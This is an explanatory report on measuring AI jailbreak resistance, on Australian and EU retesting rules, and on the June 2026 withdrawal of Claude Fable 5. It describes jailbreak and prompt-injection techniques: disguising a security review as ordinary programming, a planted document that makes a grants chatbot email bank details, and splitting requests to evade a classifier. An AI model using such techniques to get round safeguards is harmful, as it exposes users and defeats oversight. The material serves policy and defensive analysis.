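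Linking also assumes that both editions measure much the same thing. If a fifth system scores 95% on the old edition but only 60% on the new one, where the line predicts 84%, its developer may have trained it on the old attacks. The testers should leave it out when they fit the line, and they should report the discrepancy, which is more useful to a buyer than a converted score.

If the new edition has a new judge, the testers need to rescore the old answers with it. MLCommons took a similar precaution in version 0.5. Its earlier judge was meant for tests in which most answers are safe, and parts of it couldn't handle some of the long attack prompts. Goel and colleagues replaced it and rescored the answers to the plain requests, so that all the labels they compared came from the same judge.

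Grades also stop being comparable when the reference model changes. A system that gives unsafe answers 20% of the time is graded Good if the reference model does so 15.4% of the time. If MLCommons switched to a safer reference model with a rate of 8%, the same system would be graded only Fair. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has accepted a moving standard in its draft scale for rating jailbreak severity. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if it offers nothing beyond existing tools. A zero in 2028 may therefore describe a more powerful jailbreak than a zero in 2026. A moving standard is suitable for deciding what to fix this week but is a poor way to measure progress over several years.

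### Saturation and training on the test

A benchmark that is saturated for some systems can still be useful for others. FAR.AI, the research organisation that also tested ChatGPT Agent, combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if the jailbreak worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as cyberattacks. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

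The test can't show which of the two best models is stronger, or whether either improves next year, but it exposes serious weaknesses in the other two. FAR.AI treats success on such tests as a minimum standard, and testers can add harder attacks for models that meet it.

High scores may also come from training on the test. Version 0.5 takes its 1,200 requests from a public practice set, so a developer could train a model to refuse those exact requests. If the model then refused them only in their plain form, its normal score would rise, its score under attack would stay the same, and its resilience gap would widen. Training on the attacks would instead narrow the gap.

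MLCommons keeps the attacks secret from the public but describes them privately to the owners of the systems it tested, so the owners can fix the weaknesses. This protects users but also lets the owners prepare for the next test. MLCommons plans to use hidden requests in version 1.0. Fortress keeps about half of its 1,010 prompts private. If a system did much better on the public half than on an equally difficult private half, training on the public prompts would be a likely explanation.

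*JailbreakBench*, an open benchmark, criticises researchers who withhold their jailbreak prompts, because others then cannot reproduce the work. Maple and colleagues propose a compromise that gives qualified auditors and participants controlled access to the material.

### Can a fixed set represent a determined attacker?

Critics object that a fixed set of attacks cannot represent an attacker who keeps trying and learns from each failure. Cisco's study found that some models fail far more often over a conversation, and the company points out that AILuminate tests only single prompts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan's public tracker found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. The tests of GPT-5.6 are an even clearer example. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak using known techniques,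 but UK AISI's experts, who had better access, found one in every round of testing.

Goel and colleagues largely concede the point. They write that version 0.5 does not assess risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and any failure rate above zero might be almost equally dangerous. They also say that AILuminate "is not a threat benchmark", meaning that it doesn't rank the attacks. It is meant to encourage developers to improve their defences against known classes of attack, and to let companies with better safeguards prove it to customers. Maple and colleagues add that they left out conversations for now because single prompts are easier to control and reproduce.

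This is a reasonable defence of a test that sets a minimum standard. But in its announcement of version 0.5, MLCommons presents the benchmark as a way to address the difficulty of measuring "true operational resilience", which is much more than the test can do.

MLCommons could better measure how a system holds up against a determined attacker without adding any attacks to the benchmark. It records the result of every attack on every request, so it could report the share of requests for which *at least one* attack worked. This share can't be worked out from the published average. If 40% of answers under attack are unsafe, the same 40% of requests may get unsafe answers under every attack, or every request may get an unsafe answer under some attacks and a safe one under others. An attacker willing to try the whole list would succeed on 40% of requests in the first case and on all of them in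 the second.

The current judge is too inaccurate for that calculation. If it wrongly flags 29.7% of safe answers and its errors are independent, it has about a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.703^19) of flagging at least one of 19 safe answers. A system that resisted every attack would therefore appear to fail on almost every request.

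## Retesting duties in Australia and the European Union

Governments can require the operator or developer of an AI system to test it after it goes into service, whereas MLCommons can't make anyone run its benchmarks. Australia has written a standard that its agencies apply to themselves, and the European Union has passed a law that regulators enforce, mostly against companies.

### The Australian standard

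The Digital Transformation Agency (2025), which advises the Australian government on digital projects, released its *Australian Government AI technical standard* for agencies' use of AI on 31 July 2025. The standard covers a system from design to shutdown in 42 statements, which contain 148 numbered criteria, each either required or recommended. Explanatory notes add examples and methods, which are optional unless the standard specifies otherwise.

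An agency must satisfy the "required" criteria to meet the technical standard, but it doesn't have to adopt the standard. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), whose current version took effect on 15 December 2025, binds most federal departments and agencies. But applying the technical standard is only "strongly recommended", according to the policy section in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Preparedness and operations*. The same section requires agencies to have a process for AI incidents and a way for staff to report safety concerns, which staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs lacked.

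The table lists the criteria in the standard that matter most when a new attack appears.

| What the agency does | Statement | Criterion | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests safety measures, for instance with harmful inputs | 28 | 102 | Required |
| Has a red team attack the system | 28 | 104 | Recommended |
| Tests for well-known vulnerabilities | 29 | 107 | Required |
| Runs regression tests after changes | 30 | 109 | Recommended |
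| Checks readiness and manages changes at deployment | 35 | 118 | Required |
| Can return to the last stable version | 36 | 123 | Recommended |
| Tests periodically after deployment | 38 | 128 | Required |
| Monitors safety and security | 38 | 132, 138 | Required |
| Handles incidents and prevents them from recurring | 39 | 140, 141 | Required |

An agency must therefore look for well-known weaknesses, but it can meet the standard without anyone trying to find new ones. CAISI's first hijacking experiment showed how much such testing could miss. Criterion 128 doesn't require this search either, because its note refers back to the tests of the earlier evaluation stage, where adversarial testing is only recommended. The criterion also sets no testing interval, so one agency could test every month and another every two years.

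The notes to criterion 104 offer little guidance on hijacking. Most of their examples concern tampering with a system before or during training, such as poisoning its data. The example closest to jailbreaks and planted instructions is "input attack and evasion".

The standard is more useful on how to run a test. Criterion 91 is required, and its notes tell agencies to keep formal test data separate from development data and to give testers some independence from developers. Criterion 92 requires an agency to define what counts as a pass. Its notes point out that one run may not show whether a system passes if its answers vary, and suggest repeated runs with a threshold, which each agency chooses for itself.

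### The addendum on agents

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, points out in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that agents inherit the weaknesses of the language models inside them, including prompt injection. On 4 June 2026, the Digital Transformation Agency added criteria for agents to its technical standard in the *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* (2026). The addendum is "best practice guidance", and agencies that use agents are expected to apply it together with the main standard.

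Criterion AGT.6.1, in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluate*, requires agencies to test how AI agents handle unexpected inputs. Its notes include periodic re-validation and list adversarial testing as one optional method. Criterion AGT.8.1, in the same agency's *Monitor*, requires continuous monitoring, and its notes mention injection attacks on the agent's tools. The addendum thus comes closer to addressing hijacking than the main standard does, but it names no benchmark and sets no acceptable attack success rate. It also calls for simple, easily measured metrics, which may lead agencies to report an average success rate and overlook severity.

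Agencies get more specific advice on limiting the damage. Criteria AGT.3.3 and AGT.3.4 in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Design* require them to set guardrails and build in fail-safes. The notes describe automatic rollbacks, *kill switches* that stop an agent at once, and restricting agents to the information and tools they need. Such limits held up best in the AutoDojo study. They can work even against an attack that nobody has tested, so they partly make up for the weak duty to test. But the addendum treats them inconsistently, because the advice to give an agent only the tools it needs also appears under AGT.7.1, which is recommended rather than required.

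### Systems bought from a vendor

Most agencies don't build their own chatbots. The Digital Transformation Agency considers an agency that adopts the standard accountable for meeting it, whoever supplied the system, but the duties vary with who built and manages the product. If an outside company largely built and manages it, as with Microsoft's Copilot, the monitoring statements apply in full. The statements on evaluation, integration and deployment are "conditional", meaning the agency may need the vendor's agreement, or rigorous testing and monitoring, to carry them out. The standard doesn't apply to incidental AI features such as a grammar checker in desktop software.

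An agency can therefore rely on the vendor for some of the testing before launch, but the agency is responsible for retesting afterwards, because criterion 128 belongs to the monitoring stage. This is awkward in practice because the vendor controls the model and its classifiers and may change either without notice, and its terms of use may forbid attacks on the product. Unless the agency has secured permission to attack the chatbot and a copy to test on, it will find it hard to do more than watch the live service.

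The government's AI policy helps a little. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, agencies should monitor changes they did not start themselves, such as those made by a vendor, and could use contracts to obtain information on updates. Such contract terms are optional, so much depends on who negotiates the contract.

### A new attack on a public chatbot

Suppose an Australian agency runs a chatbot, built and managed by a vendor, that helps small businesses apply for grants. Applicants upload documents, such as a builder's quote, and the chatbot fills in the form, looks up earlier applications and sends emails. Researchers then publish a new technique for hiding instructions in documents. A dishonest builder could use it in a quote to make the chatbot email an applicant's bank details to a stranger.

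Someone at the agency first has to notice the publication, but none of the standard's 148 criteria assigns anyone to follow research on new attacks. Criteria 132 and 138 require the agency to monitor its own system for misuse and security problems, but monitoring would reveal the technique only after someone had used it. A careful agency would name a person to follow security warnings and give the vendor a deadline, such as two days, for passing on any that affect the product.

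Criterion 107 requires tests for well-known vulnerabilities, but the standard doesn't define how well known an attack must be, so the agency could test on Tuesday or wait until the technique appears in a standard list. Criterion 128 doesn't settle the timing either, since the next periodic test may be months away.

The standard also lets the agency choose the benchmark. For example, staff might write 50 documents containing planted instructions of the new kind and run each four times on a copy of the chatbot. If the attack succeeds in 14 of the 200 attempts (7%) and the agency has set its threshold at 10%, the chatbot passes. But if ten such documents arrived and each had an independent 7% chance of success, the chance of at least one theft would be about 52% (1 − 0.93^10).

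The policy requires an accountable owner for this use case because members of the public use the chatbot directly. That owner is the obvious person to decide what to do about the result, but it's less clear that anything requires them to make a decision. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* defines an AI incident as involving actual harm, such as injury, damage to property or a breach of rights. A published technique that has caused no harm therefore doesn't trigger the incident process unless the agency running the chatbot has widened the definition, as the policy allows.

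The rules on reassessment have a similar gap. An agency must check and update its impact assessment after a material change in the scope, usage or operation of a use case. The new technique changes the risk but none of these. If the agency has rated the chatbot high-risk, a review must go to a board or senior executive at least every 12 months, but the next one could still come 11 months after the publication. If the chatbot is already in service and the agency has not yet assessed it, the agency has until 30 April 2027 to apply the policy.

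If the owner decides to act, the agency can remove the chatbot's email-sending tool the same day, provided the contract and the product allow it. Only the vendor can retrain the model or its classifiers. When the vendor delivers a new version, criterion 118 requires readiness checks and change management. Its notes advise agencies to understand automatic model updates and the options for disabling them. Disabling updates lets the agency test the repair first, but leaves the old weakness open while the tests run. Removing the email tool in the meantime makes that delay much safer.

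The agency should also rerun old attacks and ordinary applications on the repaired chatbot, although the standard only recommends this regression testing. If the repair broke the service, the agency could return to the last stable version, as criterion 123 recommends, but that version is probably also open to the new attack.

The duties on record-keeping are firmer. Criterion 9 requires an end-to-end audit trail, and criterion 18 requires version management. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Train*, another part of the addendum, also recommends logging, approving and versioning an agent's standing instructions. An agency that did all this could later work out which version failed and who approved the repair. But no criterion in the standard requires it to share its test with other agencies that use the same product, although sharing would save them from writing their own.

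### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main duties on *providers*. These are the companies or public bodies that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and offer it or put it into service under their own name. Among the systems the Act permits, the strictest rules apply to *high-risk* ones, such as those that select job applicants, and to safety components in products such as lifts. A chatbot that helped decide who receives a welfare benefit would probably be high-risk, but one that only explains how to apply for a grant probably would not.

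Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain that level throughout its life. Robustness here mainly means coping with errors and faults. Cybersecurity means resisting outsiders who try to alter the system's use, outputs or performance, for instance with inputs designed to cause model errors. Hijacking is therefore mostly a cybersecurity matter.

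The article also requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and other relevant performance metrics. It does not expressly mention cybersecurity, where a threat benchmark would be most useful.

Article 72 requires a provider to collect and analyse data on its system's performance throughout the system's life after sale, and to use the data to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The article does not require new red teaming whenever someone publishes a new attack. But a provider that knows of an attack likely to defeat its system can hardly judge whether the system still complies with Article 15 without testing it. If the system fails, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Together, these articles create a duty to retest, but only in proportion to the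 risk and without a fixed interval.

None of this binds providers yet. The EU has postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission said it proposed a delay partly because the technical standards meant to spell out the duties were not ready. Until the duties apply, a company selling a recruitment system that a candidate can hijack through a CV isn't breaching Article 15, though it may already be breaking data protection law.

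### The most capable models

Separate rules cover *general-purpose models*, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. Article 55 applies to those with *systemic risk*, meaning that their capabilities could cause serious, large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and conduct and document adversarial testing.

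In Australia, adversarial testing is a recommendation in a standard that agencies may choose not to adopt, while for developers covered by Article 55 of the EU AI Act it is a legal duty. Article 55 also leaves the choice of tests open, but its "state of the art" requirement changes as the field advances. A developer that relied in 2027 on a list of jailbreaks from 2024 would find it hard to claim compliance, even though there is no rule specifying which list to use.

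The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Companies can sign it voluntarily and use it to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security adds three duties that bear on retesting:

- Signatories update their report on a model when they have reason to think that their case for its safety has been materially undermined, for example by a serious incident or by developments that cast doubt on earlier evaluations.
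- For their most capable models, they update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant about the model has changed.
- They keep watching a model after release, and give independent evaluators access to it.

A new universal jailbreak could plausibly trigger the first duty, because a developer's safety case often depends on its safeguards. But the developer itself decides whether it does, and has an interest in concluding that the jailbreak changes little.

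The Commission can now check such judgements. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough to establish compliance, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can request access to the model, including source code. It can require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because these powers are new, developers have little past practice from which to judge how much adversarial testing the Commission will consider enough.

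Developers can't simply refuse access for evaluations under these powers, as they can for the voluntary American and British tests. But even a recall order can't remove copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Guidance and enforceable law

| Rule | Who must test | Named benchmark | Interval | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, criterion 128 | The agency using the system | None | "Periodically" | No regulator, though auditors may review compliance |
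| EU, Articles 15 and 72 | The provider of a high-risk system | None | None fixed | National authorities, once the duties apply |
| EU, Article 55 | The developer of a model with systemic risk | None | None in the Act; six-monthly reports for top models in the Code | The Commission, since August 2026 |

The Australian approach gives the duty to the body that uses the system. The grants agency knows what its applicants upload and which tools its chatbot can use, and it can withdraw any of them without waiting for an investigation. The agency can also apply a standard immediately, and the Digital Transformation Agency could publish criteria for agents without a new law. But the officials who would have to report a bad test result may be the ones who chose the chatbot, and the standard sets no penalty if they postpone the test.

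A regulator has less reason than a developer to protect the product, and it can force a reluctant company to act. But it sees much less of how people use each system, and its procedures take time. The Commission's powers under Article 55 cover the model, while a hijacking often depends on the tools connected to it. Even if a developer meets its duties, a customer could still connect the model to a mailbox with no protection. The Act does little to address that risk until its high-risk duties apply, and many public chatbots will never be classed as high-risk.

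The two approaches can work together. If an enforceable rule required developers to warn their customers promptly about new weaknesses, an agency testing its own chatbot would know much sooner what to look for.

### Should rules name particular tests?

The grants agency had to choose its own attacks, number of attempts and threshold, and nothing stopped it from designing a test the chatbot would pass. Naming a shared test would save small agencies from writing their own, let buyers compare products, and give auditors something definite to check.

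The strongest objection to naming specific tests in official documents is that both the tests and the documents become outdated. A rule that specified AgentDojo's original attacks in 2024 would now reward systems for resisting attacks that their developers have had years to train against. Companies might also treat a pass as the end of their duty and spend nothing on looking for new weaknesses.

Australia's *Information security manual*, the set of cyber security controls maintained by the Australian Signals Directorate, used to recommend that developers address the OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications, a well-known list of security risks. In December 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) rescinded that control and added one specific to AI. The OWASP list is a catalogue of risks rather than a test, but the control depended in the same way on a document that somebody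 else revises.

The manual also shows that official guidance can change quickly. According to IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*, its AI controls were few and narrow at first, including one on prompt injection, and the June 2026 edition went further. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) changed a control under which AI applications flag actions an organisation has defined as risky. Legislation changes much more slowly, and the EU needed a new law just to change the dates in the AI Act.

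A rule could therefore set the testing procedure and let a technical body choose the attacks. The rule might require an independent tester, a minimum number of attempts, some held-out scenarios and a deadline for retesting. The technical body would publish the current attacks, or share them privately with testers, and replace them as they became outdated. If the Australian Signals Directorate took on that role and gave agencies 14 days to test against each serious new attack, the grants agency would have a test and a deadline that it could write into its contract with the vendor.

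## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model under a law designed to allow this. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to much the same effect after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The model returned about three weeks after its release, but the government and Anthropic never publicly agreed on how serious the jailbreak was.

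### From release to return

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyber misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic considers the underlying model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Someone who fully bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have something close to Mythos 5.

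Amazon called administration officials on Thursday evening to share its researchers' findings, according to the press report on which FeedBagel's *Amazon alert leads White House to force takedown of Anthropic's Fable 5* is based. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order at 5:21 pm Eastern time the next day, 12 June, according to a company statement reproduced by Willison (2026). The order barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

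The department relied on a 2018 law that lets it impose interim export controls on emerging technologies, according to HEAL Security. CNAS describes the order as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model. Export controls were an awkward tool for this problem because they restrict users by nationality, and a jailbreak works for anyone who knows it. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 and the jailbreak.

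On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

### Two accounts of severity

The administration's account comes mostly from unnamed officials. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. If so, Fable 5's safeguards failed in their main purpose.

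A senior official also complained that Anthropic hadn't taken the government's concerns seriously and had claimed that its chief executive was out of reach at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source also said officials had asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes without giving details of the problem. The government had apparently told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of Executive Order 14409, which the president had signed on 2 June. The export controls may therefore have been a response to distrust as much as to the technical finding, so their severity is weak evidence of how dangerous the jailbreak was.

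On 12 June, Anthropic described the problem as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", for which officials had given it only verbal evidence (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic later added that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

Anthropic then tried to reproduce Amazon's results on weaker models. It reports that many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

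This helps show whether Amazon's results would have given an attacker anything new. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same code, an attacker gains little by jailbreaking Fable 5 to get it. But Anthropic did not publish its prompts, the number of attempts, or how much help the weaker models received. A model given one short file and a hint that something is wrong with it has a much easier job than one searching a large program.

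The comparison also can't show what else the technique might have made possible. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In a passage Willison quotes, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Weaker models could be expected to find many of these. Neither side has published a test of the bypass on code with flaws that Mythos 5 can find but weaker models can't, which would be needed to decide between the two accounts. If Fable 5 found such flaws, the officials would be right about the danger, and if it refused or failed, Anthropic would have a much stronger case.

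Moussouris sided with Anthropic. Fable 5 had refused to review insecure code for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the work as an ordinary programming job. They then needed several manual steps to use the output. She told *The Atlantic* that this was "the model working as intended" and that Anthropic was not paying her. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the bypass easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. On her company's site, Moussouris says that she and others signed an open letter asking the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls.

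Her argument about defenders is a good reason to doubt that the order made anyone safer, because the order also took Mythos 5 away from the organisations using it for defence. Her phrase "working as intended" is less convincing, because Anthropic accepts that the technique produced a behaviour its safeguards normally block, though it considers that behaviour unlikely to be dangerous.

### What outsiders can confirm

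Amazon has said little. A spokesperson told Fox Business that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

The Commerce Department has said somewhat more, but not about severity. The government had not published the order of 12 June when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". In his letter lifting the controls, quoted in Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*, he credited the company with taking steps to address the risks and promising to look for security problems proactively. These remarks confirm that the department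 was satisfied by the end of June, but they include no test results.

The table shows who stands behind the main claims.

| Claim | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards | Officials and Anthropic |
| The workaround opened the model's full cyber abilities | Fox Business, drawing on officials |
| Weaker models could reproduce Amazon's results | Anthropic, from its own tests; outside experts argued the same |
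| A new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic alone |
| CAISI considers the safeguards "extraordinarily strong" | Anthropic alone |

The outside experts in the third row are a coalition of security specialists. According to CIO Dive, they argued that less powerful models had the same issue.

The last row matters most for public testing. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and reached the verdict given there, but CAISI has published no report to compare it with. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* mentions reports that officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations. CAISI did publish assessments of two Chinese models in July, so any such instruction did not cover all of its evaluations.

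Others have also reported CAISI's verdict in stronger terms than Anthropic did. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* states that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure. Anthropic claims only that CAISI tested the safeguards and thought highly of them, without saying what CAISI measured.

If Anthropic reports CAISI's verdict accurately, it is awkward for the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of. The department had restricted the model because of a weakness in the same safeguards that CAISI apparently admired. Both positions can be right, since a system can resist nearly every attack and still have one serious gap. Readers would need CAISI's own account to know whether its staff had tried Amazon's technique on the old version and what they had made of the result.

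### The new classifier

Anthropic repaired Fable 5 by training an improved safety classifier to recognise and block the behaviour in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the request goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The technique still works in fewer than 1% of cases. Anthropic says the model may then give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

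Blocked requests pass to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. A blocked user may therefore get much the same answer from the older model, unless its own safeguards stop the request. By Anthropic's account, this does no harm because the information was never dangerous. The administration holds that the newer model has abilities the older one lacks, in which case the repair is much more valuable because it keeps users away from them. This disagreement is unresolved, so it is unclear how much the repair achieved or how much harm the jailbreak could have done.

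The 99% figure is also hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it made, or whether a "case" is one request, one conversation or one piece of code. To support the figure with 95% confidence, a tester would need 299 independent attempts without a failure.

It also doesn't say how many more harmless requests the classifier blocks, only that it flags them more often during routine coding and debugging. Some false positives were hard to avoid. Amazon's researchers had made their request look like ordinary programming, so a classifier that catches it will also catch some programmers who are fixing their own code. CyberScoop expected the change to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive security. When Resilient Cyber used Fable 5 to look for recent research on jailbreaks, the classifiers flagged the request and it was passed to Opus 4.8.

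### The safety margin

Anthropic designed its classifiers from the start to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It calls these extra blocked requests a *safety margin*, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

An example with invented numbers shows how this helps. Suppose a classifier scores each request's danger from 0 to 1, and the truly harmful requests score above 0.8. If the classifier blocks only those, an attacker whose request scores 0.85 needs to disguise it just enough to lower the score by 0.05. If Anthropic moves the limit down to 0.5, the same attacker needs to lower the score by 0.35. A disguise that lowers the score by only 0.1 would get a request that scored 0.55 past the classifier, but that request was probably harmless anyway, and the one that scored 0.85 would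 stay blocked. Moving the limit to 0.3 would make the attacker's job harder still, but it would also block honest requests that score between 0.3 and 0.5.

Anthropic uses the margin to sort jailbreaks into three classes. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer only requests in the margin or slightly beyond it, a narrow harmful one enables a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one enables a range of dangerous behaviours. On 30 June, Anthropic classed every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor. That classification is debatable for the jailbreak UK AISI had developed before release, which got answers to single questions about exploiting software flaws.

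The classes depend on where Anthropic draws the line between harmless and harmful work. By 3 July, Anthropic had published the four categories its cyber classifiers use. Fable 5 should always block *prohibited uses*, such as writing ransomware, and *high-risk dual uses*, which security professionals need but attackers also want. It blocks a large share of *low-risk dual uses*, such as searching for vulnerabilities that other models can already find. It should allow *benign uses*, such as debugging.

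Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained fits the low-risk category, but the exploit demonstration fits less easily. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and, unlike for finding vulnerabilities, makes no exception for what other models can already do. It could reasonably reply that code any chatbot will produce isn't dangerous in practice. But then judging whether a bypass is minor requires knowing what every other widely available model can do, as well as what is on the list.

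### Why one blocked technique proves little

A classifier learns from examples and may not recognise an attack that differs from them. Anthropic designed the new classifier to detect a behaviour rather than particular words, so it is more likely to catch variants than a list of banned phrases would be. But the 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report.

Suppose the classifier stops 99% of attempts that use the original technique and 95% of those that reword it, but only 60% of those that divide the work among several requests. An attacker who tries all three will soon settle on the last and succeed four times in ten, even though the headline figure of 99% is still accurate. To find such a gap, testers would need held-out variants of the attack, and they should also run regression tests.

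Other known techniques would need separate tests too. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the security company 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on the day of its release. 0DIN had counted 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. The suspension cut the testing of Fable 5 short, so 0DIN treats 11 as a minimum, and part of the apparent improvement may come from the shorter test. Even so, the drop from 91 to 11 is large and fits other evidence that Fable 5 resisted known attacks better than its predecessors.

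A count of jailbreaks, like an average success rate, ignores how harmful each jailbreak is. It also depends on which attacks the tester chooses and what the tester counts as a success. For example, the 30 public jailbreaks that Anthropic's partner tried produced no harmful answers.

### The draft severity scale

Anthropic and the government had no agreed standard for how the company should report a jailbreak's severity or when the government should act. Anthropic therefore started work on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early draft in July. Its *Cyber Jailbreak Severity* (CJS) scale has five levels: informational (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

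A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. The score is lower if much of the output is wrong and the attacker needs expert knowledge to pick out the useful parts.
- *Breadth* is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. One that works on only a single vulnerability scores 0.
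- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill an attacker who already knows the technique needs to produce a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted person has reported in confidence, gets 0.

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. A jailbreak might greatly help an expert hacker but work only for someone very good at prompting language models. It would then score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

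If capability gain is zero, the rater stops and assigns level 0. Otherwise the rater adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. The rater may then use judgement to raise the level, but never to lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a single very dangerous output, a weakness that nobody can fix soon, and a combination with other known weaknesses. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as an example of level 4, and a simple database attack from common tutorials as an example of level 0.

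Adding the scores makes sense if each extra point multiplies the risk by about the same factor, because adding points then amounts to multiplying risks, but that assumption may not hold. Suppose jailbreak A scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes, while jailbreak B scores 1 on all four. Both total 4, so they get the same provisional level. But A might reveal an unknown flaw in software that half the world's banks use, while B might give modest help with a few minor attacks. The power to raise a level exists for cases like A, so the most important ratings may depend on judgement rather than on the sum.

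By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would be at level 0, because it gave an attacker nothing that weaker models couldn't. By the officials' account, it would score high on capability gain and probably on breadth. It was easy to use, though it took some manual steps. The press described it within days, so it would now also score high on discoverability. Using the scale would have narrowed the dispute to whether the technique produced anything that existing tools could not, which testers can determine.

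### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell, made public in December 2021, is a severe vulnerability in Log4j, a component that many programs use to record events. Anthropic uses the case to show how a jailbreak's rating can change even if the model's output stays the same.

Suppose someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to discover Log4Shell before any other tool could. The capability gain would have been large, because the attacker would have had a way into a vast number of systems whose owners didn't know about the flaw. If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets the same answer, the capability gain is zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is a level 0. An attacker could still use the answer against a computer whose owner never installed the fix, but a free scanner would have found the same opening.

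Such a moving standard helps a developer decide which jailbreak to repair first, but it also makes severity depend on other companies' AI models, because these count as existing tools. If a rival releases a capable model with poor safeguards, a jailbreak that produces the same output from a well-protected model is then rated less severe, even though the protected model's developer has not improved its safeguards and attackers are better equipped than before.

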